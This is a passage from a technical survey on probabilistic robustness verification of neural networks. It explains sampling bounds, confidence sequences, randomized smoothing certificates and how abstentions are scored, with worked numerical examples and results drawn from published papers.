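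The bound is roughly ln(1/α)/n, so reducing the failing share takes far more samples than reducing the chance of error, α, by the same factor. Showing that at most 0.1% of a region fails, with α = 0.001, takes 6,905 samples without a failure. That number doubles if α is cut to one in a million, but rises to about 6.9 million if the failing share is cut to one in a million instead.

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this argument to samples that contain failures. If k of n samples fail, the upper bound is the largest p for which k or fewer failures would have a probability of at least α. When k = 0, this bound reduces to the formula above. One failure in 100 samples gives an upper bound of 4.66% at 95% confidence.

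Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but looser. It states that the observed share falls below the true share by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Solving for t gives the upper bound

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

With no failures in 100 samples, Hoeffding's bound is 12.2%, about four times the Clopper-Pearson bound. With 10,000 samples, the two bounds are 1.22% and 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality does better when the true share of failures is near one half. In Voráček's example, 1,000 samples are enough to decide whether a probability of 0.5 is above or below 0.4 with about a two in a billion chance of error. Verification is usually concerned with rare failures, where Hoeffding's bound is loose, but *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes it as the typical way to compute probabilistic robustness.

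Even the Clopper-Pearson interval is wrong less often than its stated α allows. With 100 samples and 95% confidence, its upper bound is never below 2.95%, so it is always correct for network B, where the true share is 0.5%. Voráček gives a version of the interval that uses an extra random number and is wrong with probability exactly α.

### Assumptions behind the bounds

These formulas depend on how the evaluator collects the samples, but not on the network's size, architecture or number of inputs.

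The samples must be independent. If someone draws ten inputs and tests each ten times, the formula for n = 100 gives 2.95%, but the evidence supports only the bound for n = 10, which is 25.9%.

The samples must also come from the distribution that the claim is about. A uniform sample of network B's region supports a claim about inputs drawn uniformly from that region. If the inputs in use were spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the network would fail on 10% of them, and the 2.95% bound would be false. An evaluator doesn't know in advance what distribution an attacker's inputs will follow.

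Finally, the evaluator must not decide how much to sample, or which samples to keep, after seeing the results, unless the method accounts for this. Suppose the true failing share is just above 2.95%. A batch of 100 samples has a 5% chance of containing no failures and so producing a false bound. An evaluator who discards every batch that contains a failure and draws another has about a 64% chance of producing a false bound within 20 batches.

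### Stopping early

A fixed sample size can waste a lot of computation. In randomized smoothing, each certificate typically uses 100,000 samples, but Voráček points out that the first ten may already show that certification will fail. It is worse if 100,000 samples turn out to be too few, because the first test has used up the whole error allowance and the verifier cannot draw more samples and test again.

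One solution is to divide the allowance among the stages beforehand. Voráček describes an earlier scheme that tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and then 120,000 samples, with an allowance of α/4 at each stage. The chance of an error at one or more stages is at most the sum of the four allowances, which is α. Voráček's own version checks the results each time the sample size doubles and allows an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th check. The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the total chance of an error stays within α even if the number of checks is unlimited.

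The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − α, all contain the true value. The verifier can therefore stop at any point.

We can also build a confidence sequence by imagining bets against a claimed failing share. Suppose the claimed share is 2.95%, and a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each sample at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so we can reject the claim at α = 0.05 if it does. A gambler who always stakes everything on "no failure" gains about 3% per sample and reaches 20 units after 100 samples without a failure. This is the zero-failure bound again. By this argument, a verifier may apply it at any point, provided that the first failure ends the test for good.

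A single failure would bankrupt this gambler, so practical methods also stake some money on failures. Voráček sets the stakes according to the frequencies seen so far. In a test on smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10, this method needed 531 samples on average to decide whether an input was certifiably robust at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while the four-stage scheme needed 1,976.

### Verifiers that sample

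*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that only needs to run the network. The user chooses a threshold θ for the share of the region that fails, a tolerance η and a chance of error δ. If the true share is above θ + η, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at most δ, so a "yes" supports the claim that at most θ + η of the region fails. If the share is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

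PROVERO first runs easy tests, such as whether the share is far above the threshold, and tests closer to the threshold only if necessary. It divides δ equally among all the tests it might run. Baluta and colleagues give an example with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. If the true share is 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples, while estimating the share directly to the same precision would take over 55 million.

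They tested 38 image classifiers with between about 3,000 and 50 million hidden units. PROVERO answered more than 95% of cases on the digit classifiers and more than 98% on the five largest networks. ERAN, a sound verifier, timed out on all five, but PROVERO was solving an easier problem. For network B, it would return "yes" with at least 99% probability if θ and η were both 0.01, one of the settings used for the large networks, and "no" with at least 99% probability if both were 0.001.

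Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest radius at which the failing share stayed below about 0.1%. This radius had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest change that a PGD attack needed, over 25 images per network. The radius may help to rank networks, but it does not limit how close the nearest counterexample is. A network with a few counterexamples close to the test input can have a larger radius than one with many further away.

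In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) count the inputs that violate a property instead of asking whether any exist. They prove that exact counting is #P-complete. It is at least as hard as ordinary verification, since a count of zero means the property holds. They therefore also offer a randomized approximate count with a provable probabilistic bound.

Blohm and colleagues extend sampling from one region to the whole distribution of inputs. They draw inputs at random and use a separate method, the "oracle", to measure each one's distance to the nearest counterexample. They look for inputs that the network classifies with confidence at least κ but that have a counterexample closer than ρ. If the sample contains none, such inputs make up less than a fraction ε of the distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ.

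This holds for all values of κ and ρ at once, so a user can choose them after seeing the sample. The required sample size depends on ε and δ but not on the number of inputs or classes. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 6,500 inputs. If the user fixed a single pair of values in advance, the zero-failure bound would require only 299. The limit for confident predictions alone is ε divided by their share of all predictions. If at least a tenth of predictions are confident, a limit of 1% overall becomes a limit of 10% among them.

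The strength of the guarantee depends on the oracle, which may be a verifier or an attack. The result limits how often confident predictions lack robustness if the oracle is a sound verifier, but only how often the attack succeeds if it is an attack. The bound on the error from random sampling is valid in both cases.

Conformal methods compare a new sample with earlier ones. If a verifier draws 100 inputs and records the smallest margin, a further random input has at most a 1 in 101 chance of a smaller margin, because each of the 101 inputs is equally likely to have the smallest. This figure is an average over all the samples the verifier might have drawn. For the sample it actually drew, we can still say with 95% confidence that at most 2.95% of the region has a smaller margin. On network B, the true minimum margin is −1, but in about 37% of runs the smallest of 100 sampled margins is 1.

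Reachability tools, such as NNV in its probabilistic mode, use this idea to build a set that contains most of a network's outputs. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV's developers added this mode because it scales better to larger networks and inputs.

Liu and colleagues do something similar for YOLO, a family of networks that locate objects in images. They estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 GB of memory for such a network. Their method uses one sample to set the proportions of a box around the normal output and a second, independent sample to set its size. An optimization solver then checks whether the object is still detected for every output in the box. The solver's check is deterministic, but the sampling still leaves the final claim with a failing share and a chance of error.

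For a failing share of 1% and an error chance of 0.001, the method's formula requires 2,444 samples in the second step. The zero-failure argument would require only 688, because the stretch factor is the largest value in an independent sample. Unlike with randomized smoothing, the method's result applies to the original network.

### Proving a failure probability without sampling

A verifier can also bound the share of inputs that fail with no chance of error. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) does this by dividing the region into boxes and computing sound bounds on each. A box in which every input passes lowers the upper bound on the failing share, and a box in which every input fails raises the lower bound. The verifier splits the remaining boxes again.

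On network B, halving the region seven times leaves only the inputs from 0.984375 to 1 unresolved, so the failing share is at most 0.78%. One more split shows that every input from 0.9921875 to 1 fails, which is 0.39% of the region. The true share is therefore certain to be between 0.39% and 0.78%, a much tighter range than the 95% bound from 100 samples.

The table compares this method with ε-ProVe, a sampling tool from Marzari's group, on three of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. It shows the share of inputs that violate a safety property. The exact figures come from a third tool, whose running times Boetius and colleagues took from an earlier paper.

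| Network | Certain bounds, 10 seconds | Certain bounds, 1 hour | ε-ProVe, 99.9% confidence | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | at most 3.61% (65 s) | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | at most 0.73% (20 s) | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | at most 4.52% (57 s) | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) |

For two of these networks, ten seconds of branch and bound gave a tighter upper bound than ε-ProVe, with no chance of error. Branch and bound also gave a tighter bound in less time than ε-ProVe in 13 of a larger set of 36 cases.

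These networks have only five inputs, and the method scales poorly as inputs are added. On an income-prediction benchmark, it solved problems with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour time limit with eight. Network size had little effect on that benchmark, even at 10,000 neurons. Sampling avoids this limit on the number of inputs, so PROVERO can handle image classifiers. Boetius and colleagues also leave rounding errors in their probability calculations for later work.

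### Many certificates at once

An α of 0.001 applies to one certificate. If a verifier checks 10,000 test images at this level, it may issue up to ten false certificates on average. Ten false certificates would raise certified accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is small compared with the sampling error of a test set. But nobody can claim with 99.9% confidence that all the certificates are correct.

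The Bonferroni correction supports that stronger claim by dividing α by the number of tests. If each of 10,000 tests is run at one in ten million, the chance of even one false certificate is at most 0.001, whether or not the tests are independent. For the zero-failure bound, the sample size grows with ln(1/α), so each certificate in this example needs only about 2.3 times as many samples as it would at 0.001. The divisor has to include every attempt, so if the verifier tried 10,000 images and certified 6,000, the divisor is 10,000.

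An evaluator who tests 20 radii and reports the largest one that passes is also running several tests, so the chance of a false report can reach 20α. No correction is needed if the evaluator fixes the radii in advance, tests them from the smallest upwards and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. A false report would then require the smallest tested radius at which the claim is false to pass, which happens with probability at most α.

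Error chances also add up when one conclusion depends on several probabilistic results. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) studies a smoothed classifier whose noise level varies with the input. One certificate shows that the answer is stable at a fixed noise level, with an error chance of α, and another shows that the noise level itself is constant nearby, with an error chance of β. Both are correct with probability at least 1 − α − β, and the combined guarantee extends only to the smaller of the two certified radii.

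## Randomized smoothing: which classifier is certified, and how surely

A verifier that samples a region and finds no failures can only bound the fraction of the region that fails. Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but its certificates can cover every input within a radius because it certifies a different classifier from the original network.

The method starts with any base classifier f and a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier g is defined by

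g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + e) = c) is largest,

where e is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each coordinate. If x moves slightly, the distribution of its noisy copies barely changes. The class probabilities behind g therefore change gradually, even where f changes its answer abruptly.

### The smoothing theorem

Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for such classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one. Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2. Then g returns A at every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

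R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 the radius is about 0.64.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with p. Suppose an attacker moves the input by a vector δ of length d. We want the f that returns A with probability p around x but as rarely as possible around x + δ. Such an f should return A at points that are common among noisy copies of x and rare among noisy copies of x + δ. The further a point lies in the direction of δ, the more the shifted noise favours it, so the worst f returns A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and another class beyond it. The boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x to give A a probability of p. After the shift, A's probability is

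Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which is above 1/2 exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a shift of 0.5 can lower A's probability to 0.61 at worst, and A still wins. A shift of 0.7 can lower it to 0.45.

Put another way, Φ⁻¹ of A's probability can't change by more than 1/σ per unit of distance. The five-run proof for network A used such a limit, derived from the network's formula, but smoothing imposes one on any f, whatever its size or architecture.

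If p is all we know about f, R is the largest radius we can certify, because for the worst-case f, g's answer changes just beyond R. But for a particular f, g may be far more robust than the certificate shows.

### CERTIFY, line by line

The theorem is exact and involves no chance of error. But nobody can compute p exactly for a large network and Gaussian noise, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY:

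1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of x, run f on each, and note the most common class. Call it A.
2. Draw n new noisy copies and count how often f returns A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on A's probability that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, using the Clopper-Pearson interval.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The usual settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. All the statistical uncertainty enters at step 3. If the lower bound is correct, no input within the radius changes g's answer, but if the bound is too high, the radius may be too large. CERTIFY is therefore probabilistically sound at level α for the claim that g returns A for every input within the radius, without exception.

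CERTIFY needs the second sample because choosing a class for its high count biases that count upwards. Suppose f returns two classes with probability 1/2 each. Then g has no definite answer at x, and any certificate is false. If the verifier used one sample for both steps, an unusual excess of either class could produce a false certificate, with a probability of as much as 2α. In CERTIFY, the first sample fixes the class, so only an excess of that class in the second sample can produce one. If step 1 picks the wrong class, that class has a probability of at most 1/2, so CERTIFY abstains with probability at least 1 − α.

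### A certificate for g when f has a counterexample

Suppose f takes one real number and gives the correct class everywhere except on [0.49, 0.50]. At the point 0 with σ = 0.25, the noise lands in the bad interval with probability Φ(2) − Φ(1.96), or about 0.00225, so p is about 0.99775. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99775) is about 2.84, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.84, or about 0.71.

The input 0.49 is well inside this radius, and f misclassifies it. The certificate is still correct because g classifies it correctly: about 98.4% of noisy copies of 0.49 land outside the bad interval. g is correct everywhere, since an interval of length 0.01 contains at most about 1.6% of the noisy copies of any input.

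We computed p from the formula for f, so this certificate has no chance of error. CERTIFY would typically return a slightly smaller radius, about 0.69.

An f can also be more robust than its g. Suppose f is correct only on [−0.1, 0.1]. It is then robust at 0 for any radius below 0.1, but only 31% of the noisy copies of 0 fall in that interval. If f returns the same wrong class everywhere else, g returns that class at 0, and CERTIFY will probably certify the wrong answer. Because a certificate shows only that g's answer is stable, certified accuracy must count only the certified answers that are also correct.

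Smoothing makes no difference for network B, because averaging removes a narrow band of errors but not one that continues indefinitely. If we extend the network's formula beyond the region [−1, 1], it is correct below x = 0.99 and wrong from there on. With two classes and a single boundary, g changes its answer at the same point as f, and the exact value of p gives a certified radius of 0.99 for every σ. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for any two-class linear classifier.

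In practice, f must also classify noisy images well. A network trained only on clean images usually doesn't, so Cohen and colleagues add noise to the training images. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of g on unaltered images fell from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.

### The ceiling set by sampling

Suppose f returns the same class for every possible input. Then g is robust at every radius, but CERTIFY cannot establish this from a finite sample. If all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), so the radius is at most

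σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.99993 and the radius about 3.81σ. The table gives the maximum radius for other sample sizes at the same α.

| Samples | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 |

Cohen and colleagues say that 4σ needs roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000. Taking more samples soon requires a lot of compute. *RRISE* puts the time to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with 100,000 samples each at over 1,500 GPU-hours (*RRISE*, 2026).

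The ceiling explains why published curves of certified accuracy drop suddenly to zero. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which uses 10,000 samples, reports that a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 has a certified accuracy of 34.8% at radius 1.5 and 0% at radius 2. The ceiling is 1.60, so the certified accuracy at radius 2 would be 0% however robust g is.

The formula can also reveal errors in published tables. One table by Cohen and colleagues lists a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 for a classifier with σ = 0.5, which is impossible with 100,000 samples. Their more detailed table lists 0% for that classifier and 19% for the one with σ = 1.

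### Approximate certified accuracy

The best-known result of Cohen and colleagues is a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. They call it "certified" in the abstract but "approximate certified accuracy" in the table. The 49% is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returned the correct class and a radius of at least 0.5. The true certified accuracy of g is the share for which g is correct throughout that radius. The two can differ because each certificate has a chance of up to α of being false.

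Their Appendix D turns the approximate figure into a lower bound. Suppose CERTIFY succeeds on Y of m test images. Each image for which g is not robust has a chance of at most α of being counted in Y by mistake, so such mistakes should be rare. Bernstein's inequality limits how far their number can exceed its average. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy is at least

[Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

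Cohen and colleagues used 500 images in their ImageNet test. With α = ρ = 0.001, the formula lowers a score of 49% to 48.0%. On CIFAR-10, where they ran certification on all 10,000 test images, it lowers a score of 43% to 42.8%. They considered the difference negligible and reported the approximate figures.

### Tighter statistics

Voráček's randomized Clopper-Pearson interval uses a random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to raise the limit imposed by sampling. When all n samples agree, the lower bound rises from α^(1/n) to (α/W)^(1/n).

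With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, W = 0.5 raises the largest radius only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, while W = 0.01 raises it to 4.07σ. In one run in a thousand, W is below α, so the bound reaches 1 and the radius is unlimited. The bound is valid only if the evaluator draws W once, because redrawing W until it is small would let them certify almost any radius.

A larger gain can come from the runner-up class. The full theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives the radius as

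R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the top class's probability and p_B an upper bound on every other class's. CERTIFY simply sets p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining probability belonged to one rival. If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.2, CERTIFY must abstain, but the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ.

Bounding both probabilities means dividing α between them, which usually loosens each bound only slightly. In a test on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček found that bounding both raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61. A simple correction for many classes would divide α among all of them. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the method in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) typically corrects for only three to five.

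### Derandomized smoothing

If the noise has only a small number of possible values, a verifier can try them all and compute p exactly. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, do this for attacks that can set the pixels in one small square to any values, such as a sticker on a road sign.

Their base classifier receives only a vertical band of the image, s pixels wide, with everything else blanked out. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over all positions of the band. An image w pixels wide has w positions, counting those that wrap around the edge, and an m × m patch overlaps the band at m + s − 1 of them. At each of these positions, the patch can remove one vote from the leading class and add one to a rival, so it can reduce the lead by at most 2(m + s − 1).

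CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. If each band is 4 pixels wide, a 5 × 5 patch touches 8 of the 32 bands. A lead of 17 votes is therefore safe wherever the patch is and whatever it contains.

No step of this calculation uses sampling, so the certificate is sound in the ordinary sense, with no failure probability α. It still applies to the vote and not to the base classifier. An earlier smoothing defence kept a random 45 of the 784 pixels in a digit image. That allows about 4 × 10^73 selections, too many to enumerate, so it had to rely on samples.

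For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of test images, compared with 30.3% for an earlier method based on interval bounds. For 42 × 42 patches on ImageNet, they certified 13.9%. These figures assume that the attack is confined to a single square patch. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects to this assumption because artifacts in medical imaging, for example, may be irregular or spread over several regions.

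### Recent results

Gaussian smoothing remains one of the two leading approaches against ℓ2 attacks on large images, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Much of the recent progress comes from using a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier, as in diffusion purification. The theorem holds for any base classifier f, so the diffusion model and the ordinary classifier together can serve as f.

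The table compares approximate certified accuracy on ImageNet in 2019 with the figures *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reported in December 2025 for diffusion-based smoothing. Each entry uses the best noise level tested. The newer figures use a tenth as many samples per image.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, diffusion baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% |
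| 1.5 | 29% | 34.8% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 24.0% |

At radius 1, an attacker could change one colour value by its full range, or 1,000 values by about 8 of their 255 steps each.

On CIFAR-10, the same diffusion-based method reaches a certified accuracy of 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 28.6% at radius 1. At radius 1.75 and above, every method in the paper's CIFAR-10 table is below 10%. A classifier that always answers "cat" would score 10% at every radius, because a tenth of the test images are cats and its answer never changes. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) warns of this problem and recommends reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy.

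The other leading approach uses no noise and instead builds networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs. A single run gives a certified ℓ2 radius, and the certificate is deterministic and applies to the network itself. Such networks have long performed poorly on ImageNet, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled theirs to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind.

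## Abstention in randomized smoothing as a kind of "unknown"

The smoothed classifier g has a definite answer for every input, except in exact ties, but a program can only estimate that answer from samples. When the votes are too close, the program abstains. Cohen and colleagues describe two programs that do this. An evaluator runs CERTIFY to obtain a certified radius, and a deployed system runs PREDICT to classify inputs.

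### How many votes each program needs

CERTIFY abstains unless its lower bound on the leading class's probability is above 1/2. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, the class needs at least 66 votes. If its true probability were 1/2, it would get 66 or more votes with probability 0.0009, which is within α, but 65 or more with probability 0.0018, which is too high.

PREDICT uses a single sample. It takes the two classes with the most votes and tests whether an even split between them could plausibly have produced the counts. The test is two-sided because either class could have taken the lead by luck, and this doubles these probabilities. With two classes, the leading class then needs 67 votes instead of 66.

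| Samples | Votes CERTIFY needs | Votes PREDICT needs, with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 (66%) | 67 (67%) |
| 1,000 | 550 (55.0%) | 553 (55.3%) |
| 10,000 | about 5,156 (51.6%) | about 5,166 (51.7%) |
| 100,000 | about 50,490 (50.5%) | about 50,521 (50.5%) |

If the leading class has probability 0.6, PREDICT abstains about 91% of the time with 100 samples but about 0.1% of the time with 1,000.

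With more than two classes, PREDICT can answer where CERTIFY abstains. Suppose the leading class gets 45 of 100 votes, the runner-up gets 15, and several other classes share the remaining 40. PREDICT returns the leading class, because 45 to 15 is far from an even split. CERTIFY would abstain on the same counts, because the leading class needs at least 66 votes.

The α in PREDICT limits wrong answers: the program returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. It does not limit abstentions. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, mix up the two when they write that PREDICT abstains with probability at most α. On unattacked ImageNet images, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues measured abstention rates of 12% with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. (One sentence in their appendix gives 4% for 10,000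 samples, but the table beside it and the main text give 1%.)

### How far the comparison with "unknown" goes

An abstention, like a verifier's "unknown", means that robustness was not established, though the classifier may still be robust. One of Cohen and colleagues' constructions shows this. Let σ = 1, and let f return class 1 everywhere except on [−0.67, 0.67]. That interval never contains more than 49.7% of the noisy copies of any input, so g returns class 1 everywhere and is robust at every radius. At x = 0, class 1 has a probability of only 50.3%, and CERTIFY with 10,000 samples abstains in more than 99% of runs. With a million samples, it nearly always certifies a radius, but one of only about 0.003.

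More computation usually reduces both kinds of non-answer. PREDICT's abstention rate falls towards zero as the sample grows, unless the two leading classes are exactly tied. CERTIFY's rate does so only if the leading class has more than half of the probability. Otherwise CERTIFY almost always abstains, however many samples it draws, because it assigns all the remaining probability to one other class. These abstentions come from a loose bound, as a verifier's "unknown" often does, rather than from sampling noise.

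Some newer methods remove this cause of abstention by bounding the rivals separately. The procedure in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) abstains only if the leader's lower bound is no higher than its rivals' highest upper bound. With ten classes, α = 0.001 and 1,000 samples, 450 votes for the leader and 200 for the runner-up would give bounds of about 0.40 and 0.25, so it would not abstain. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) instead uses the first sample to identify the two leading classes and the second to bound their probabilities. If the runner-up is unclear, it falls back on CERTIFY's rule. When the same intervals both select the two classes and bound their probabilities, the error allowance α has to cover every class that could have been selected, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized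 Smoothing* gives a counterexample to splitting it in two.

Another approach is to change f to raise the leader's probability, which more samples only measure more precisely. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) does this by averaging the scores of several networks. The noise affects each network somewhat differently, so the average fluctuates less and the leader wins more of the votes. Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks increased the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over that of their best member.

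An evaluator can restart an ordinary verifier with a longer time limit without weakening the eventual proof, but repeating a randomized test can raise the chance of a wrong answer. Suppose a deployed system reruns PREDICT with 100 samples until it gets an answer, and the most likely class has a probability barely above 1/2. Each run returns an answer only about 0.09% of the time, and almost half of those answers are wrong. The system's final answer is therefore wrong almost half the time, even though each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a wrong answer.

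Voráček's confidence sequences avoid this problem because they account in advance for repeated checks. After each sample, the procedure can conclude that the leader's probability is high enough for the chosen radius, conclude that it is too low, or remain undecided and continue sampling. CERTIFY reports the last two cases in the same way, although further sampling could help only in the undecided case.

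Robustness at a given radius can also remain unknown when CERTIFY does not abstain. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct with a positive certified radius on 57% of images, but with a certified radius of at least 1 on only 37%. For the 20% of images where it was correct with a positive radius below 1, whether g is robust at radius 1 remains unknown.

A verifier's "unknown" goes to an evaluator, usually before deployment, whereas PREDICT's abstention goes to the user, and somebody has to decide what the system does next.

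### What a certificate means at run time

Suppose CERTIFY returns class A and radius R for an image x, and an attacker then submits an altered image x′ within that radius. If the certificate is correct, g(x′) is A, and when the deployed system runs PREDICT on x′, it returns a class other than A with probability at most α. Allowing for a false certificate as well, the total chance of a wrong answer is at most 2α, or 0.2% at the usual setting.

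This limit applies to one query. PREDICT draws new noise each time, so an attacker who can resubmit the same image gets more chances at a wrong answer. With 100 samples and a top class whose probability is barely above 1/2, each query has about a 0.04% chance of returning the wrong class. Over 1,000 queries, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 35%.

PREDICT can still abstain on inputs within the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can look for an x′ where A is only slightly more probable than the runner-up, so PREDICT often abstains. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 and a certified radius of 0.64, a shift of 0.5 can lower A's probability from 0.9 to 0.61. PREDICT then abstains about 87% of the time with 100 samples, but only about 0.01% with 1,000.

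They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a definite lead. In the same example, for PREDICT to return A at least 99% of the time, A's probability at x′ must be at least about 0.77 with 100 samples, 0.59 with 1,000 and 0.53 with 10,000. The smoothing theorem guarantees these probabilities within radii of 0.28, 0.53 and 0.61, respectively. If the deployed system uses 100 samples, an operator who wants protection against abstentions as well as errors should therefore quote a radius of 0.28 instead of 0.64.

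### Scoring abstentions

An evaluator can count abstentions as errors, list them separately or accept them as safe refusals. The table applies these choices to Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results for PREDICT. The last three columns are alternative headline figures calculated from the same counts.

| Samples | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, out of all images | Correct, out of answered images | Correct or abstained |
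|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 65% | 73.9% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 68% | 70.8% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 69% | 69.7% | 70% |

The largest sample scores best if abstentions count as errors, but the smallest scores best if they are left out or accepted, even though all three rows describe the same g. Most of the images that the larger samples resolved were ones that g gets wrong, so the smallest sample avoided errors by abstaining on them. A program that always abstains would score 100% in the last column.

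Certified accuracy counts abstentions as errors, which suits a claim about what an evaluator has established. For a deployed system, the right score depends on the consequences of abstaining. A clinic can pass a scan to a doctor when the classifier abstains, but a vehicle in traffic may have no such fallback. Listing all three counts lets readers weight them for their own application.

In attack tests, abstentions can also make a defence look better than it is, since an attack may fail merely because the model did not answer. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to limit what a model's answers reveal about its inputs, therefore makes the model return a label every time when it measures how well privacy attacks succeed. It does report abstentions when it measures certified radii, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee.

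### Segmentation: abstaining pixel by pixel

A segmentation network assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. Images in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, have 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, so a certificate for one image combines about 2.1 million claims. If a certifier gives the whole image the smallest radius of any pixel, abstaining on one pixel leaves the image without a certificate.

SegCertify, by Fischer and colleagues, abstains on individual pixels and certifies the rest. The user chooses a threshold τ of at least 1/2. The smoothed classifier returns a pixel's leading class if that class's probability under noise is above τ, and otherwise abstains. All certified pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75. Some abstentions therefore follow from the classifier's definition. Others occur because the sample provides too little evidence or because the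 wrong class led in the first, smaller sample.

Testing more pixels together raises the number of votes each one needs. With τ = 0.75 and 100 samples, a pixel tested alone at α = 0.001 needs 89 votes. Dividing α among 2.1 million pixels raises this to 98. SegCertify uses the Holm correction, which tests the clearest pixels first and divides α among only those that remain. Once about 77% of the pixels have passed, 97 votes are enough.

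This also explains why certified accuracy in Fischer and colleagues' 300-sample results collapsed when they raised τ above 0.92, after falling gradually up to that point. At τ = 0.931 and above, even 300 votes out of 300 do not meet the standard for the first pixel, so the procedure must abstain on the whole image.

On full-resolution Cityscapes images with τ = 0.75, SegCertify abstained on 11% of pixels at σ = 0.25 and 40% at σ = 0.5. Fischer and colleagues list abstentions in a separate column. At σ = 0.25, accuracy was 88% and each image took 93 seconds, compared with 97% and half a second for an undefended network.

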